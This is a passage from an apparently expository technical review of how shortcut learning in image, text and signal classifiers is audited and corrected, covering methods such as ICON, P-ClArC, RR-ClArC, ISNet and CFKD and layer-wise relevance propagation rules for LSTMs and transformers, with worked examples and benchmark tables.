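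For each image, the audit divides the three relevance maps into grid cells and ranks the cells by relevance. It then measures how well the audited model's ranking agrees with the attribute model's, after removing what the reference model's ranking can explain. If $r_{TA}$, $r_{TB}$ and $r_{AB}$ are the correlations between the audited model's ranking ($T$), the attribute model's ($A$) and the reference model's ($B$), the result is the partial correlation

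$$\rho = \frac{r_{TA} - r_{TB}\,r_{AB}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{TB}^2)(1 - r_{AB}^2)}}.$$

Suppose both $r_{TB}$ and $r_{AB}$ are 0.5. If $r_{TA}$ is 0.25, $\rho$ is zero, because the reference map accounts for all the agreement between the other two maps. If $r_{TA}$ is 0.6, $\rho$ is about 0.47, which suggests that the audited model uses regions that show the attribute but aren't needed for the task. The comparison should also reduce the salience problem, since a bright object is likely to stand out in all three maps.

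The audit then groups images with similar patterns, much as SpRAy does. The 20% of images it ranked most at risk contained well over 20% of the model's errors. Masking the suspected regions gave mixed results. On chest X-rays, masking regions chosen separately for each image reduced ResNet-50's 41.4-point gap between the best and worst groups by 11.8 points. Random masks reduced it by 2.1 points on average, though the effect varied a lot. On tissue images from different medical centres, masking the suspected regions widened the gap.

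Achara and colleagues suggest that staining and scanner differences spread across the whole tissue image, so no small set of regions contains the shortcut. The control was also weaker for tissue images, because the ResNet-50 trained on approximately balanced images still had a gap of 28 points, compared with 40 points for the audited model.

Le and colleagues examined individual neurons in the last layer before classification. They used Grad-CAM to find the region each neuron responds to, then calculated the fraction of that region inside a hand-drawn outline of the suspected shortcut. If 80 of a neuron's 100 highlighted pixels are inside the outline, its score for that image is 0.8. The neuron's final score is its average over 50 images.

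The researchers applied this to a ResNet-18 that distinguished malignant from benign skin lesions. Almost half of the benign training photographs had a coloured patch next to the lesion, but none of the malignant ones did. When the researchers added a patch to the test images, the network recognised only 37% of malignant lesions. Switching off all neurons with scores above 0.7 raised the figure to 40%.

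Many other neurons responded to the patch in some photographs and to the lesion in others, so the shortcut was not confined to a few neurons that a developer could easily pick out. Neurons that responded only to the shortcut were even harder to find in vision transformers. The score also has the same weakness as other heatmaps, because a neuron's response to a patch doesn't show how much the patch affects the prediction.

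An audit of named concepts can test for shortcuts that have no specific location in the image. The developer labels several hundred images with every concept that might matter, such as age, sex, scanner settings and the presence of a ruler. Developers often then train a linear probe, a simple model that predicts one concept from a layer's activations. If the probe succeeds, the layer contains information about the concept, but the model may not use it.

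Correlated concepts can also mislead a probe. Suppose a layer's activations depend only on sex, and income has a correlation of 0.6 with sex in the audit data. A probe could then explain 0.6² = 36% of the variation in income from the layer, although the model has learned nothing about income.

In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) therefore analyse all the concepts and the correct label together. Their method finds combinations of concepts that vary most strongly with combinations of activations. It then divides the variation in the layer among the concepts, starting with the strongest. It assigns each weaker concept only the variation that the stronger ones haven't explained, so income would get none in the example above. The method also reports how much variation none of the concepts explains.

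To test ICON, researchers inserted the dark circular edge of a microscope lens into photographs of skin lesions. They audited a model that had never seen this feature in training, using images in which the edge was increasingly common among melanomas. As the correlation grew, the probe's normalised score for the feature rose to 12%, while ICON's stayed below 1% in the last two layers. For models that had learned the shortcut, ICON's score rose to as much as 43% as the link in the training data strengthened. The relevance maps in the watermark study largely failed to distinguish models that had learned a shortcut from those that had not.

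ICON also found a shortcut in a model that predicted binge drinking from brain scans. The model was right 60.0% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and its last layer mainly reflected the participants' sex. When Rane and colleagues retrained it on a subset of the data in which sex no longer predicted drinking, its accuracy fell to 53.3%. The smaller training set may account for some of the drop, but the result supports the finding that the model used sex as a shortcut.

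Assigning shared variation to the strongest concept reduces false alarms, but it could also hide a shortcut. If the ruler appeared beside every cracked tile in the audit data and no intact ones, the method could not tell the ruler from the label. The audit data therefore need some cracked tiles without the ruler or intact tiles with it. The method also assumes that the layer represents concepts linearly, and Rane and colleagues recommend confirming its results with separate tests.

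The list of concepts also limits the audit. In a model that predicted age from brain scans, age explained about 77% of the variation in the output, and the other 30 concepts together explained less than 1%. The remaining 22% or so could come from concepts missing from the list or from relationships that a linear method can't capture, and the audit can't show which.

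## Correcting a model once a shortcut is confirmed

Suppose the roof-tile factory has confirmed that its model treats the yellow ruler as a sign of a crack. The easiest corrections change only the training data or the network's last layer. Others change the hidden layers or the training objective, and the most resource-intensive one generates new images.

### Changing the data or the last layer

One fix is to delete the photographs with rulers and retrain the model, but this also removes examples of cracks. If 90 of 100 cracked tiles and 10 of 100 intact ones have a ruler beside them, only 10 cracked tiles remain. Keeping equal numbers of all four combinations of label and ruler leaves 40 of the 200 photographs, 10 of each.

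Developers can also add the confounder to images of the other classes, so that it no longer predicts the label. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* tested this on ImageNet by pasting artefacts into training images and fine-tuning VGG-16 for ten epochs. One artefact was the cut lines on jigsaw puzzles. When every validation image had these lines, the accuracy of a network with ordinary fine-tuning fell sharply, while the corrected network still classified about half of the images correctly. For a watermark on garbage trucks, the correction made hardly any difference. The method also requires an artefact that can be pasted into a picture, so it can't correct for a feature like gender.

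Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) keeps the images as they are and gives more weight during training to the groups with the largest errors. It requires a group label for every training image.

Deep feature reweighting (DFR) retrains only the last layer, on a small set with equal numbers of images from each group. It assumes that the earlier layers already detect cracks and that the last layer gives the ruler too much weight. In the tests by Delzer and Bender, this set usually had only eight images per group, all taken from the original training data. The networks had mostly memorised these images, so there was almost no error left to learn from. On the ovarian follicles, where the set had 93 images per group, DFR raised the average group accuracy from 72.5% to 82.7%. DFR's developers recommend using images that the network has never seen, so the method can probably do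 better than it did in these tests.

### Removing a direction from the hidden representation

Projective class artifact compensation (P-ClArC) adds a step between two layers that gives every image the same amount of the confounder. It represents the confounder as a direction in the layer's outputs, called a concept activation vector. If $a$ is the list of outputs for an image, $v$ is the concept vector scaled to length 1, and $z$ is a reference point, the new outputs are

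$$h(a) = (I - vv^\top)\,a + vv^\top z = a + \big(v^\top z - v^\top a\big)\,v.$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix. The first term removes the part of $a$ that lies along $v$, and the second adds the part of $z$ that lies along $v$, where $z$ is the average over images without the confounder.

In a small example, a layer has two outputs, $a_1$ and $a_2$, and the model computes its "cracked" score as $s = a_1 - 4$. For images of cracked tiles, the outputs average (9, 7) with a ruler in the image and (6, 3) without one. The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so the unit vector in that direction is $v = (0.6, 0.8)$. The reference point is $z = (6, 3)$, and $v^\top z = 3.6 + 2.4 = 6$.

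An intact tile with a ruler has the outputs (5, 10). Its score is 1, so the model wrongly calls it cracked. Since $v^\top a = 3 + 8 = 11$, the projection subtracts 5 times $v$:

$$h(a) = (5, 10) - 5\,(0.6, 0.8) = (2, 6).$$

The score is now −2, and the tile passes. An intact tile without a ruler has the outputs (2, 6), and the projection leaves them unchanged because $v^\top a$ is already 6.

The correction works in this example because the crack changes the outputs in a direction at right angles to $v$. If the estimated vector were (1, 0) instead, the projection would set the first output of every tile to 6, and the model would classify every tile as cracked. Something similar can happen in real networks. In *From Hope to Safety*, Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2023) applied P-ClArC to a VGG-16 that recognised blond hair partly by the absence of a collar. Accuracy on ordinary test images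 fell from 93.7% to 56.6%. They expect some loss whenever the shortcut and useful features overlap in the hidden layer.

The concept vector should come from images of a single class, since otherwise it would also contain the difference between cracked and intact tiles. Many developers train a linear classifier to separate images with the confounder from images without it, and use the classifier's weights as the vector. But those weights also cancel noise, much as a model gives weight to a suppressor. Dreyer and colleagues instead used the covariance between the outputs and the confounder label. For a feature that is either present or absent, this vector points along the difference between the average outputs with and without the feature. When they added an artefact to images and measured the average change in VGG-16's outputs, the covariance vector had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with that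 change, compared with less than 0.6 for the classifiers' vectors.

Even a carefully calculated vector can capture the wrong feature if the example images share more than one. In *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, the ImageNet photographs of stoles with rounded corners all showed the same person in the same blue stole. Applying P-ClArC at a late layer mainly reduced the relevance of the stole, and the relevance of the corners rose.

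### Penalising sensitivity to the shortcut

Right-reason class artifact compensation (RR-ClArC) uses the same kind of vector but changes the network's weights instead of its hidden outputs. During fine-tuning, it adds a penalty to the usual classification error:

$$L = L_{\text{class}} + \lambda\,\big(\nabla_a s(a)\cdot v\big)^2.$$

The term in brackets is the slope of the score along the confounder's direction, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. In the tile example, the gradient of $s = a_1 - 4$ is (1, 0), so the slope is 0.6 and the penalty is $0.36\lambda$. Fine-tuning could replace the score with $s = 0.8a_1 - 0.6a_2 - 0.5$, whose slope along $v$ is zero. The new score is 2.5 for the average cracked tile and −2.5 for the intact ones, with or without a ruler. The layers up to the one that supplies $a$ have to stay frozen, or $v$ would no longer point towards the ruler.

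RR-ClArC can also correct a single class. Dreyer and colleagues added a timestamp to ImageNet photographs of tench, a kind of fish, and then corrected the resulting shortcut. P-ClArC lowered accuracy on classes such as "digital clock", where numerals are legitimate evidence. RR-ClArC avoided this by penalising only the "tench" score.

An older method, Right for the Right Reasons (RRR), penalises the gradient at pixels that someone has marked as irrelevant. It cannot do much about a shortcut that covers the whole image. A VGG-16 that estimated age from hand X-rays had learned to use brightness, and its accuracy on brightened images was 49.8%. RRR left that accuracy unchanged, while RR-ClArC raised it to 77.7% with no loss of accuracy on ordinary images. RR-ClArC lengthened training by about 20%, compared with 73% for RRR.

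### Training against background relevance

ISNet applies a penalty to the relevance map itself. It computes LRP maps during training, mostly with the epsilon rule, and penalises relevance in the background:

$$L = (1 - P)\,L_{\text{class}} + P\,L_{\text{LRP}}.$$

$L_{\text{LRP}}$ grows with the amount of relevance outside the object, positive or negative. $P$, between 0 and 1, sets the balance. This works because every step of LRP is differentiable, so the training software can calculate how each weight affects the map.

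For every training image, ISNet needs a foreground mask that marks the pixels belonging to the object. People can draw the masks, or another network can produce them. The trained classifier needs neither masks nor LRP, so it runs as fast as an ordinary one. The method can't remove a shortcut inside the mask, such as hospital-specific colour in the cells.

The original ISNet computes one map per class for every training image, because a background feature can change the prediction by lowering the scores of the losing classes. Training time therefore grows with the number of classes. Bassi, Decherchi and Cavalli (2024), in *Faster ISNet for Background Bias Mitigation on Deep Neural Networks*, estimate that training on 120 dog breeds would take about two months. They propose three versions that need only one or two maps per image and took about a day. One of them, Selective ISNet, starts LRP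 from

$$\eta_c = \ln\frac{P_c}{1 - P_c},$$

where $P_c$ is the softmax probability of the class with the lowest score. Because $P_c$ depends on every class score, a single map can show background features that affect any of them.

To test these networks, Bassi and colleagues added a number identifying the breed to the background of each dog photograph. They measured the average AUC over pairs of breeds with the correct number, with no number, and with misleading numbers.

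| Network | Correct number | No number | Misleading number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 1.000 | 0.547 | 0.454 |
| RRR | 0.941 | 0.569 | 0.465 |
| Selective ISNet | 0.799 | 0.798 | 0.799 |
| Selective ISNet, with penalties in hidden layers too | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| Separate network that erases the background first | 0.896 | 0.897 | 0.897 |

RRR failed because the network reduced its gradients everywhere instead of learning to rely on the dogs. The ISNets' scores hardly changed between the three test sets, which is good evidence that the numbers in the images no longer affected their classifications.

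On chest X-rays from hospitals that had supplied no training data, an ordinary network had an average F1 score of 0.546 over three diagnoses, compared with 0.770 for Selective ISNet. Erasing everything outside the lungs before classification gave only 0.645, partly because the classifier could still use the outline of the erased area.

### Adding counterfactual images

A counterfactual is an image edited as slightly and realistically as possible to change the model's prediction. If the factory's model relies on the ruler, adding a ruler to an image can change the prediction from "intact" to "cracked". Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) uses such images as new training data.

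A teacher, normally a human expert, looks at each edited image. If the edit added a ruler but no crack, the teacher says the tile is still intact, and CFKD adds the image to the training set with that label. If the edit added a convincing crack, CFKD discards the image. The new images therefore mostly fill the rare groups, and the developer never has to label rulers. CFKD can work when a group has no images at all, whereas Group DRO and DFR need examples from every group.

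The method takes a lot of computation and human effort. Delzer and Bender trained a diffusion model, which generates realistic images, for each dataset and made four counterfactuals for every training and validation image. With 1,000 images, a human teacher would have to judge about 4,000 pictures. Instead of a human, they used a network trained on balanced data as the teacher, so the results rest on the assumption that the expert is usually right.

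### How the methods compare

Delzer and Bender applied five of these methods to the networks they had trained on their nine small, confounded dataset variants. The table shows average group accuracy on the test images, in per cent. All the methods except CFKD used the true group labels, and P-ClArC included some fine-tuning after the projection.

| Variant | Uncorrected | CFKD | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | Group DRO | DFR |
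|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 | **94.5** | 79.6 | 78.6 | 61.3 | 52.1 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 | 91.5 | **92.4** | 85.2 | 77.1 | 73.9 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 | **79.6** | 68.7 | 65.9 | 56.3 | 57.5 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 | **86.6** | 80.5 | 65.6 | 64.0 | 58.2 |
| Blond, symmetric | 72.7 | **79.1** | 74.5 | 74.4 | 73.0 | 73.1 |
| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2 | **87.2** | 78.6 | 77.1 | 77.2 | 76.9 |
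| Tissue, symmetric | 55.3 | 78.7 | **81.3** | 72.1 | 72.6 | 63.2 |
| Tissue, asymmetric | 75.4 | 75.4 | 75.1 | 81.5 | 81.0 | **81.8** |
| Follicles | 72.5 | **83.9** | 79.8 | 76.6 | 79.2 | 82.7 |

CFKD had the best result in six of the nine cases and was the only method that helped much with hair colour, where the confounder was gender. But on the asymmetric Camelyon17 tissue images, it left the average unchanged, and worst-group accuracy fell from 42.1% to 36.2%. Delzer and Bender could not find the cause. The edited images looked plausible to them, though a pathologist might have seen what was wrong.

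P-ClArC was less effective on most datasets, but it improved the average every time and took only a minute or two to fine-tune. RR-ClArC sometimes needed more than 200 passes through the data, and small changes to its settings could change the results a lot.

When labels from SpRAy replaced the true ones, RR-ClArC's average group accuracy on the symmetric smiling images fell from 68.7% to 57.0%, while P-ClArC's fell only from 65.9% to 64.6%. Wrong labels in the validation set had led Delzer and Bender to select a worse RR-ClArC model. Another RR-ClArC model trained with the same SpRAy labels did about as well on the test images as the best model with true labels, so poor concept vectors were not the main problem.

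### Choosing a model with two validation images

Selecting a model was unreliable even with correct labels. Each rare group except the follicles had two validation images, so its measured accuracy could only be 0%, 50% or 100%. A single image could change the average over the four groups by 12.5 points.

On a symmetric dataset, a poorly corrected model that is right half the time in both rare groups has a 1 in 16 chance of getting all four validation images from those groups right. If a developer tries 50 settings that produce models like this, and their errors are independent, there is a 96% chance that at least one gets a perfect score. A good model that is right 90% of the time has a 34% chance of missing at least one of the four images. The developer can therefore easily reject the good model and keep a poor one that scored perfectly by chance.

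This problem affects P-ClArC and RR-ClArC more than DFR and Group DRO, which have fewer settings to try. On the asymmetric hair-colour images, applying P-ClArC after the first layer gave the best validation result, but applying it after the sixth gave the best test result. CFKD avoids the problem by selecting the model whose counterfactuals the teacher most often judges to have really changed class.

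The best remedy is to collect more validation images from the rare groups. For a group accuracy of 80%, the standard error is about 28 percentage points with two images and 4 with 100. If new photographs are scarce, it may be better to use some for validation than to add them all to the training set.

### Checking the corrected model

A clean relevance map after correction doesn't prove that the shortcut is gone, especially if the correction trained the network to produce clean maps. GAIN, for example, trains a network against Grad-CAM maps. On the dog photographs, its AUC stayed at about 0.80 whichever number was in the background. But on the chest X-rays, the network learned to produce Grad-CAM maps that didn't show its reliance on the background. Its F1 score at the new hospitals was 0.466, lower than the ordinary network's.

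Bassi and colleagues report encouraging test results for training against LRP maps, but their claim that it is immune to this is too strong. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* cites evidence that a network can be altered to give almost arbitrary attribution maps without changing its predictions, and concludes that penalising maps offers no general guarantee.

A very small network shows how LRP can miss a shortcut. Let $r$ be the strength of the ruler in the image, and let the "cracked" score be

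$$s = \text{ReLU}(r) - \text{ReLU}(r - 1).$$

At $r = 3$, the score is 3 − 2 = 1. Under the basic rule, the first neuron passes a relevance of 3 to the ruler. The second has a relevance of −2, but because of its bias it passes on 3/2 times that, which is −3. The ruler's total relevance is therefore zero, yet removing it lowers the score from 1 to 0. The epsilon rule with a small $\epsilon$ gives almost the same result. The score stays flat as long as $r$ is above 1, so a method that uses only the slope misses the effect of removing the ruler.

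RR-ClArC has a similar weakness because it also penalises a slope. Dreyer and colleagues checked their corrected models with TCAV, here the share of images for which the score rises along $v$. A value of 0.5 means that the direction has no consistent effect. For a VGG-16 that had learned to use an almost invisible artefact in skin photographs, RR-ClArC brought this value to 0.49. It also raised accuracy on images with the artefact from 34.9% to 57.0%, but accuracy on ordinary images was 74.3%, so the artefact still changed many predictions.

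To check whether the shortcut is gone, the factory should repeat its intervention test on tiles that were not used to train or choose the model. If it is gone, the ruler will change the corrected model's predictions about as rarely as the green card does. The staff should also measure the worst group accuracy on a balanced test set, because a model that labels every tile as cracked would pass the intervention test too. If the ruler no longer affects predictions but accuracy is still low for one group, the model may have another shortcut, and the staff can screen its relevance maps again.

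## Using LRP on transformers, text and signals

Researchers have mostly used LRP to look for shortcuts in image classifiers. Two problems could limit its use outside vision. LRP might not give sensible relevances for other kinds of model, or it might give relevances in which a person can't recognise a shortcut. Researchers have largely solved the first problem for the most common networks, although they still disagree about some of the rules. The second problem remains serious for many kinds of signal.

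### Gates in recurrent networks

The LRP rules for convolutional networks divide a neuron's relevance among the terms of a weighted sum. Networks for text and signals often multiply two activations instead, and a product has no separate terms to divide the relevance among. For example, if a neuron outputs 0.5 × 4 = 2, setting either factor to zero reduces the whole output to zero.

Long short-term memory networks (LSTMs) contain many such products. An LSTM reads a sequence one step at a time and updates a memory $c_t$:

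$$c_t = i_t \odot z_t + f_t \odot c_{t-1}.$$

Here $z_t$ is the information from the current step, such as a word, and $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. The input gate $i_t$ controls how much of the new information enters the memory, and the forget gate $f_t$ controls how much of the old memory remains. Both gates take values between 0 and 1 that depend on the input.

The addition follows the usual rule. If the current word adds 0.5 to an entry of the memory and 1.5 remains from earlier words, a quarter of the relevance goes to the current word and the rest to the previous step. Samek and colleagues describe three rules for the products. The table shows how each rule divides the relevance $R$ of a product between a gate $g$ and the signal $s$ it multiplies.

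| Rule | Gate | Signal |
|---|---|---|
| Signal-take-all | 0 | $R$ |
| Proportional | $\frac{g}{g+s}R$ | $\frac{s}{g+s}R$ |
| Equal | $\frac{1}{2}R$ | $\frac{1}{2}R$ |

The proportional rule treats the product of a gate and a signal as if it were a sum, which can badly distort the relevance scores. If the gate is 0.5 and the signal is −0.4, the denominator is 0.1, so the gate gets 5 times the product's relevance and the signal gets −4 times.

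Arras, Montavon and colleagues (2017) proposed the signal-take-all rule for products of a gate and a signal in *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis*. The rule treats the gate like a weight, which affects how relevance flows but receives none itself. A nearly closed gate makes the product small, so the product receives little relevance to pass on to the signal.

Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, later derived the rule from deep Taylor decomposition. They model the relevance of the product as

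$$R(z_g, z_s) = \text{sigm}(z_g)\cdot\tanh(z_s)\cdot c,$$

where $z_g$ and $z_s$ are the sums inside the gate and the signal neuron, and $c$ is a constant. The sigmoid function in the gate never reaches zero, so the relevance is zero only when $z_s = 0$. The nearest root point therefore changes the signal and leaves the gate alone, which gives the signal all the relevance. The approximation is good when $\tanh$ is close to linear, meaning that the signal is weak.

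According to Samek and colleagues, the signal-take-all rule clearly outperformed the other two on standard LSTMs, though other rules can be better for LSTMs with a modified design. The original test used a network that read sentences in both directions and rated their sentiment on five levels. LRP with this rule also did better than a related gradient method in that test. *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* (2019) adds that LRP is no longer equivalent to gradient times input in an LSTM, even with the basic rule. It also found that occlusion, which deletes inputs, gave inconsistent results on a toy task with a single hidden unit, so it isn't always a safe alternative.

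### Attention in transformers

Most current language models are transformers, which divide a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represent each token as a list of numbers. Vision transformers do the same with small patches of an image. An attention layer lets each token collect information from the others. It computes a query, a key and a value for every token, stores them in the matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, and calculates

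$$Z = \frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad A = \text{softmax}(Z), \qquad O = AV.$$

The attention score $Z_{ji}$ measures how well the query of token $j$ matches the key of token $i$, and $d$ is the length of a key. The softmax turns each row of scores into attention weights that add up to 1. The output for token $j$ is the average of all values, weighted by row $j$ of $A$. Both matrix products multiply activations by other activations, and the softmax makes each weight depend on all the scores in its row.

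*XAI for Transformers* (2022) identifies attention and layer normalisation as the main causes of unreliable explanations in transformers. Its method, CP-LRP, treats the attention weights as constants, much as the signal-take-all rule treats a gate. The output is then a weighted sum of the values with fixed weights, so the queries and keys get no relevance.

Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, send relevance through the attention weights as well. Their rule for products gives half the relevance to each factor:

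$$R_{A_{ji}} = \sum_p \frac{A_{ji}V_{ip}}{2O_{jp} + \epsilon}\,R_{O_{jp}}, \qquad R_{V_{ip}} = \sum_j \frac{A_{ji}V_{ip}}{2O_{jp} + \epsilon}\,R_{O_{jp}}.$$

The relevance of the weights then passes through the softmax to the attention scores:

$$R_{Z_{ji}} = Z_{ji}\Big(R_{A_{ji}} - A_{ji}\sum_{i'} R_{A_{ji'}}\Big).$$

This softmax rule is gradient times input for that one layer, and it doesn't conserve relevance. A softmax over $n$ zeros still outputs $1/n$ for each token, so part of its output doesn't come from the scores. That part acts like a bias and absorbs some of the relevance. The product rule then splits each score's relevance equally between its query and key.

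Layer normalisation divides a token's activations by their standard deviation. Doubling all the activations hardly changes the result, so a Taylor expansion around the current activations assigns almost no relevance to the inputs. Both methods treat the standard deviation as a constant and pass the relevance back unchanged.

A small example shows how the attention rules differ. A classifier attends to two tokens in a film review, "superb" and "film". Their attention scores are 1.1 and 0, which the softmax turns into weights of about 0.75 and 0.25. Their values are 4 and 0, so the output is 0.75·4 + 0.25·0 = 3.

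CP-LRP gives all 3 points of relevance to the value of "superb". AttnLRP splits them equally between that value and its attention weight, 1.5 each. The softmax rule then passes 1.1·(1.5 − 0.75·1.5) = 0.41 of the weight's share to the attention score and absorbs the other 1.09.

| Method | "superb", value | "superb", attention score | "film", value | "film", attention score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
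| CP-LRP | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AttnLRP | 1.5 | 0.41 | 0 | 0 |
| AttnLRP, with 1 added to both scores | 1.5 | 0.79 | 0 | −0.38 |

In the last row, adding 1 to both attention scores leaves the attention weights and the output unchanged, but it changes the relevances because the softmax rule multiplies by the score itself. The word "film" lowers the output by taking a quarter of the attention away from "superb", and without it the output would be 4. Yet AttnLRP gives "film" negative relevance with one offset and none with the other.

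### Tests of the attention rules

Achtibat and colleagues tested their method with pixel-flipping. They deleted image patches or text tokens in order of relevance, once starting with the most relevant and once with the least. The table gives the area between the two curves of the model's output, and a larger area is better.

| Method | Vision transformer, ImageNet | LLaMA 2, film reviews | LLaMA 2, next word on Wikipedia |
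|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| CP-LRP, epsilon rule in linear layers | 2.53 | 1.72 | 7.85 |
| CP-LRP, gamma rule in linear layers | 6.06 | – | – |
| AttnLRP | 6.19 | 2.50 | 10.93 |

Sending relevance through the attention weights made a considerable difference for the language model, but nearly all the improvement for the vision transformer came from using the gamma rule in the linear layers. AttnLRP also uses this rule in the linear layers of vision transformers. Achtibat and colleagues saw a lot of noise in maps of vision transformers but none in those of language models.

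*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, BlackboxNLP workshop, 2025) criticises both of AttnLRP's new rules. It first shows that the product rule isn't implementation-invariant. For example, the function $x_1x_2x_3$ outputs 24 for inputs of 2, 3 and 4. A network that multiplies the first two inputs first gives the three inputs relevances of 6, 6 and 12, while a network that multiplies the last two first gives them 12, 6 and 6.

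One experiment tested this with two networks that classify handwritten digits using an attention layer without a softmax. The networks had the same weights and computed the same function, but multiplied the matrices in a different order. The correlation between their AttnLRP maps was 0.79, when it should have been 1. Standard transformers have a softmax between the two matrix products, so the multiplications can't simply be reordered, and this experiment doesn't show how large the effect is in practice.

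You et al. also compared relevance with leave-one-out scores, which measure how much the model's output changes when one token is removed. They used BERT, an older language model, on two sets of film reviews. On short reviews, the correlation was 0.22 for AttnLRP and 0.52 for CP-LRP, which skips the softmax. On longer reviews, it was 0.25 and 0.26, respectively. Skipping the softmax helped most in the middle and later layers.

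Leave-one-out scores are an imperfect measure of importance, however. If a review says both "superb" and "brilliant", removing either word may change little, so both get low scores even though the prediction depends on the pair. The paper's own deletion tests suggest this matters. On the longer reviews, the gap between the two deletion orders was 3.14 for leave-one-out, 6.36 for AttnLRP and 6.75 for CP-LRP. On the short reviews, AttnLRP was slightly ahead of CP-LRP, at 0.83 to 0.79. The softmax rule clearly causes some errors, but these results don't show that CP-LRP is better for every purpose.

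The best rule also depends on the model. In *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) used a task with a known answer, in which a language model chooses between the singular and plural form of a verb. They explained the difference between the two forms' scores on about 29,000 sentences, using only correct predictions, and checked how often one of the two most relevant tokens belonged to the verb's subject. ALTI-Logit is another method that divides a score among tokens.

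| Model | LRP with constant attention weights | AttnLRP | ALTI-Logit | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT base | 68.8% | 77.5% | – | 8.0% |
| GPT-2 small | 73.8% | 70.5% | 86.7% | 27.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 69.0% | 88.4% | 69.0% | 24.1% |

Arras and colleagues could not explain why the ranking changes between such similar models. They also found that the sign of the relevance hardly distinguished the subject from other tokens, so a token with positive relevance is not necessarily evidence the model needs.

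For vision transformers, the practical consequences are fairly mild. The two attention rules score almost the same once the linear layers use the gamma rule, and You et al. didn't test vision transformers. But the gamma rule can remove class information, so comparing maps for two classes is still important. A developer can compute both CP-LRP and AttnLRP maps and then mask any suspicious region. Even a full set of leave-one-out scores is practical to compute, since a 224 by 224 pixel image has only 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels.

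Software is also becoming less of an obstacle. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) describes DynamicLRP, which follows the graph of operations that a library records during the forward pass, so it doesn't need a separate implementation for each kind of model. Researchers have also started using relevance in other methods for language models. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) uses AttnLRP's token relevances to reduce false statements by models that read both text and images. *Attribution-Guided Continual Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) extends AttnLRP's product rule to the model's weights and uses the results to guide fine-tuning. These two papers show that LRP is practical for large language models, but neither tests whether it reveals shortcuts.

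### Recognising a shortcut in text

A relevance map of a text is easy to display because software can highlight the words. LRP assigns a relevance score to each number in a word's representation, and the word's relevance is the sum of these scores.

Arras, Horn and colleagues (2017), in *What is relevant in a text document?*, applied LRP to two models that sorted newsgroup posts by topic. One was a convolutional network that read words in order, and the other was a linear classifier that used only word counts. LRP identified relevant words better than sensitivity analysis did. The two models were about equally accurate, but the network scored higher on a measure of how much a model's explanations reveal about a document's topic.

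Some shortcuts would be obvious in such a map. For example, if one person wrote most of the posts about motorcycles, a classifier might rely on that person's name, and a reader who saw the name highlighted would understand the problem.

Developers can also screen a whole set of texts by counting which words are most often relevant. Samek and colleagues did this for a network that uses an LSTM to read questions about computer-generated scenes and then answers them. They found the three most relevant words in each of about 150,000 validation questions and counted them by type of question. For questions about the number of objects, LRP most often selected "many", "how" and "what", while gradient times input selected "things", "objects" and "the". A source name or a date near the top of such a list would be worth checking as a possible shortcut.

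Many text shortcuts involve more than one word, which makes them much harder to see. In one task, a model is given two sentences and must classify whether the first implies the second. Models often learn to answer yes when the sentences share most of their words, so they may predict that "the teacher thanked the pilot" implies "the pilot thanked the teacher". A relevance map could highlight every word in both sentences without revealing that the model relies on the repetition. A method that assigns relevance to pairs of words, as BiLRP does for pairs of patches, would suit this shortcut better.

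A shortcut can also look like sensible evidence. *Clever Hans Effect Found in Automatic Detection of Alzheimer's Disease through Speech* (2024) mentions classifiers that were supposed to tell translated texts from original ones but relied partly on the topic. Highlighted nouns would not have looked suspicious in that case. Models can also rely on a token's position, for example if the first of several answers is usually correct. According to *Revisiting LRP*, earlier versions of LRP for transformers ignore positional encoding, the part of the input that represents each token's position, and therefore lose the relevance that belongs to position.

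Methods that don't use relevance maps can find some of these shortcuts. *Leaving the barn door open for Clever Hans* (2024) trained simple classifiers to predict benchmark answers from single words and pairs of neighbouring words. If such a classifier does well, the data contain a possible shortcut, though a larger model may not use it.

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) tests whether a classifier uses shortcuts found in its training data. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes patterns, such as "the second sentence contains a negation", as short programs that return true or false. The method keeps patterns that predict a label in two separate parts of the data. It then checks whether the classifier predicts that label too often on examples that have the pattern but a different label.

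The last step, an intervention test, is harder for text than for images. Lapuschkin and colleagues could cut a source tag out of a horse photograph, and it would still show a horse. But deleting "never" from "she never left" reverses the meaning, so the correct label may change too. Changing the sentence to "she stayed" removes the word and keeps the meaning. In *UNMASK*, one language model writes such edits, the program checks that the pattern is gone, and another language model checks that the meaning still supports the same label. The method then measures how much the probability of the suspected label falls.

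On the sentence-pair task, the test confirmed nine of ten patterns for BERT but only six for RoBERTa, a similar model. RoBERTa didn't rely on the patterns linked to contradiction, although they predicted the label in the data that both models had trained on. On a sentiment task, the test confirmed none. Relevance maps could suggest patterns for such a procedure, but Ravuru and Srivastava found known shortcuts without them.

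### Gait recordings

*Explaining the unique nature of individual gait patterns with deep learning* (Horst, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2019) used LRP on recordings of people walking. Fifty-seven healthy people walked barefoot along a 10-metre path 20 times each. Force plates measured the forces between their feet and the ground, and infrared cameras tracked markers on their bodies to calculate joint angles. The researchers trained several kinds of model to identify the person from a single stride.

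The task was easy. Using only the ground forces, a convolutional network identified 99.1% of the strides correctly and a linear support vector machine identified all of them.

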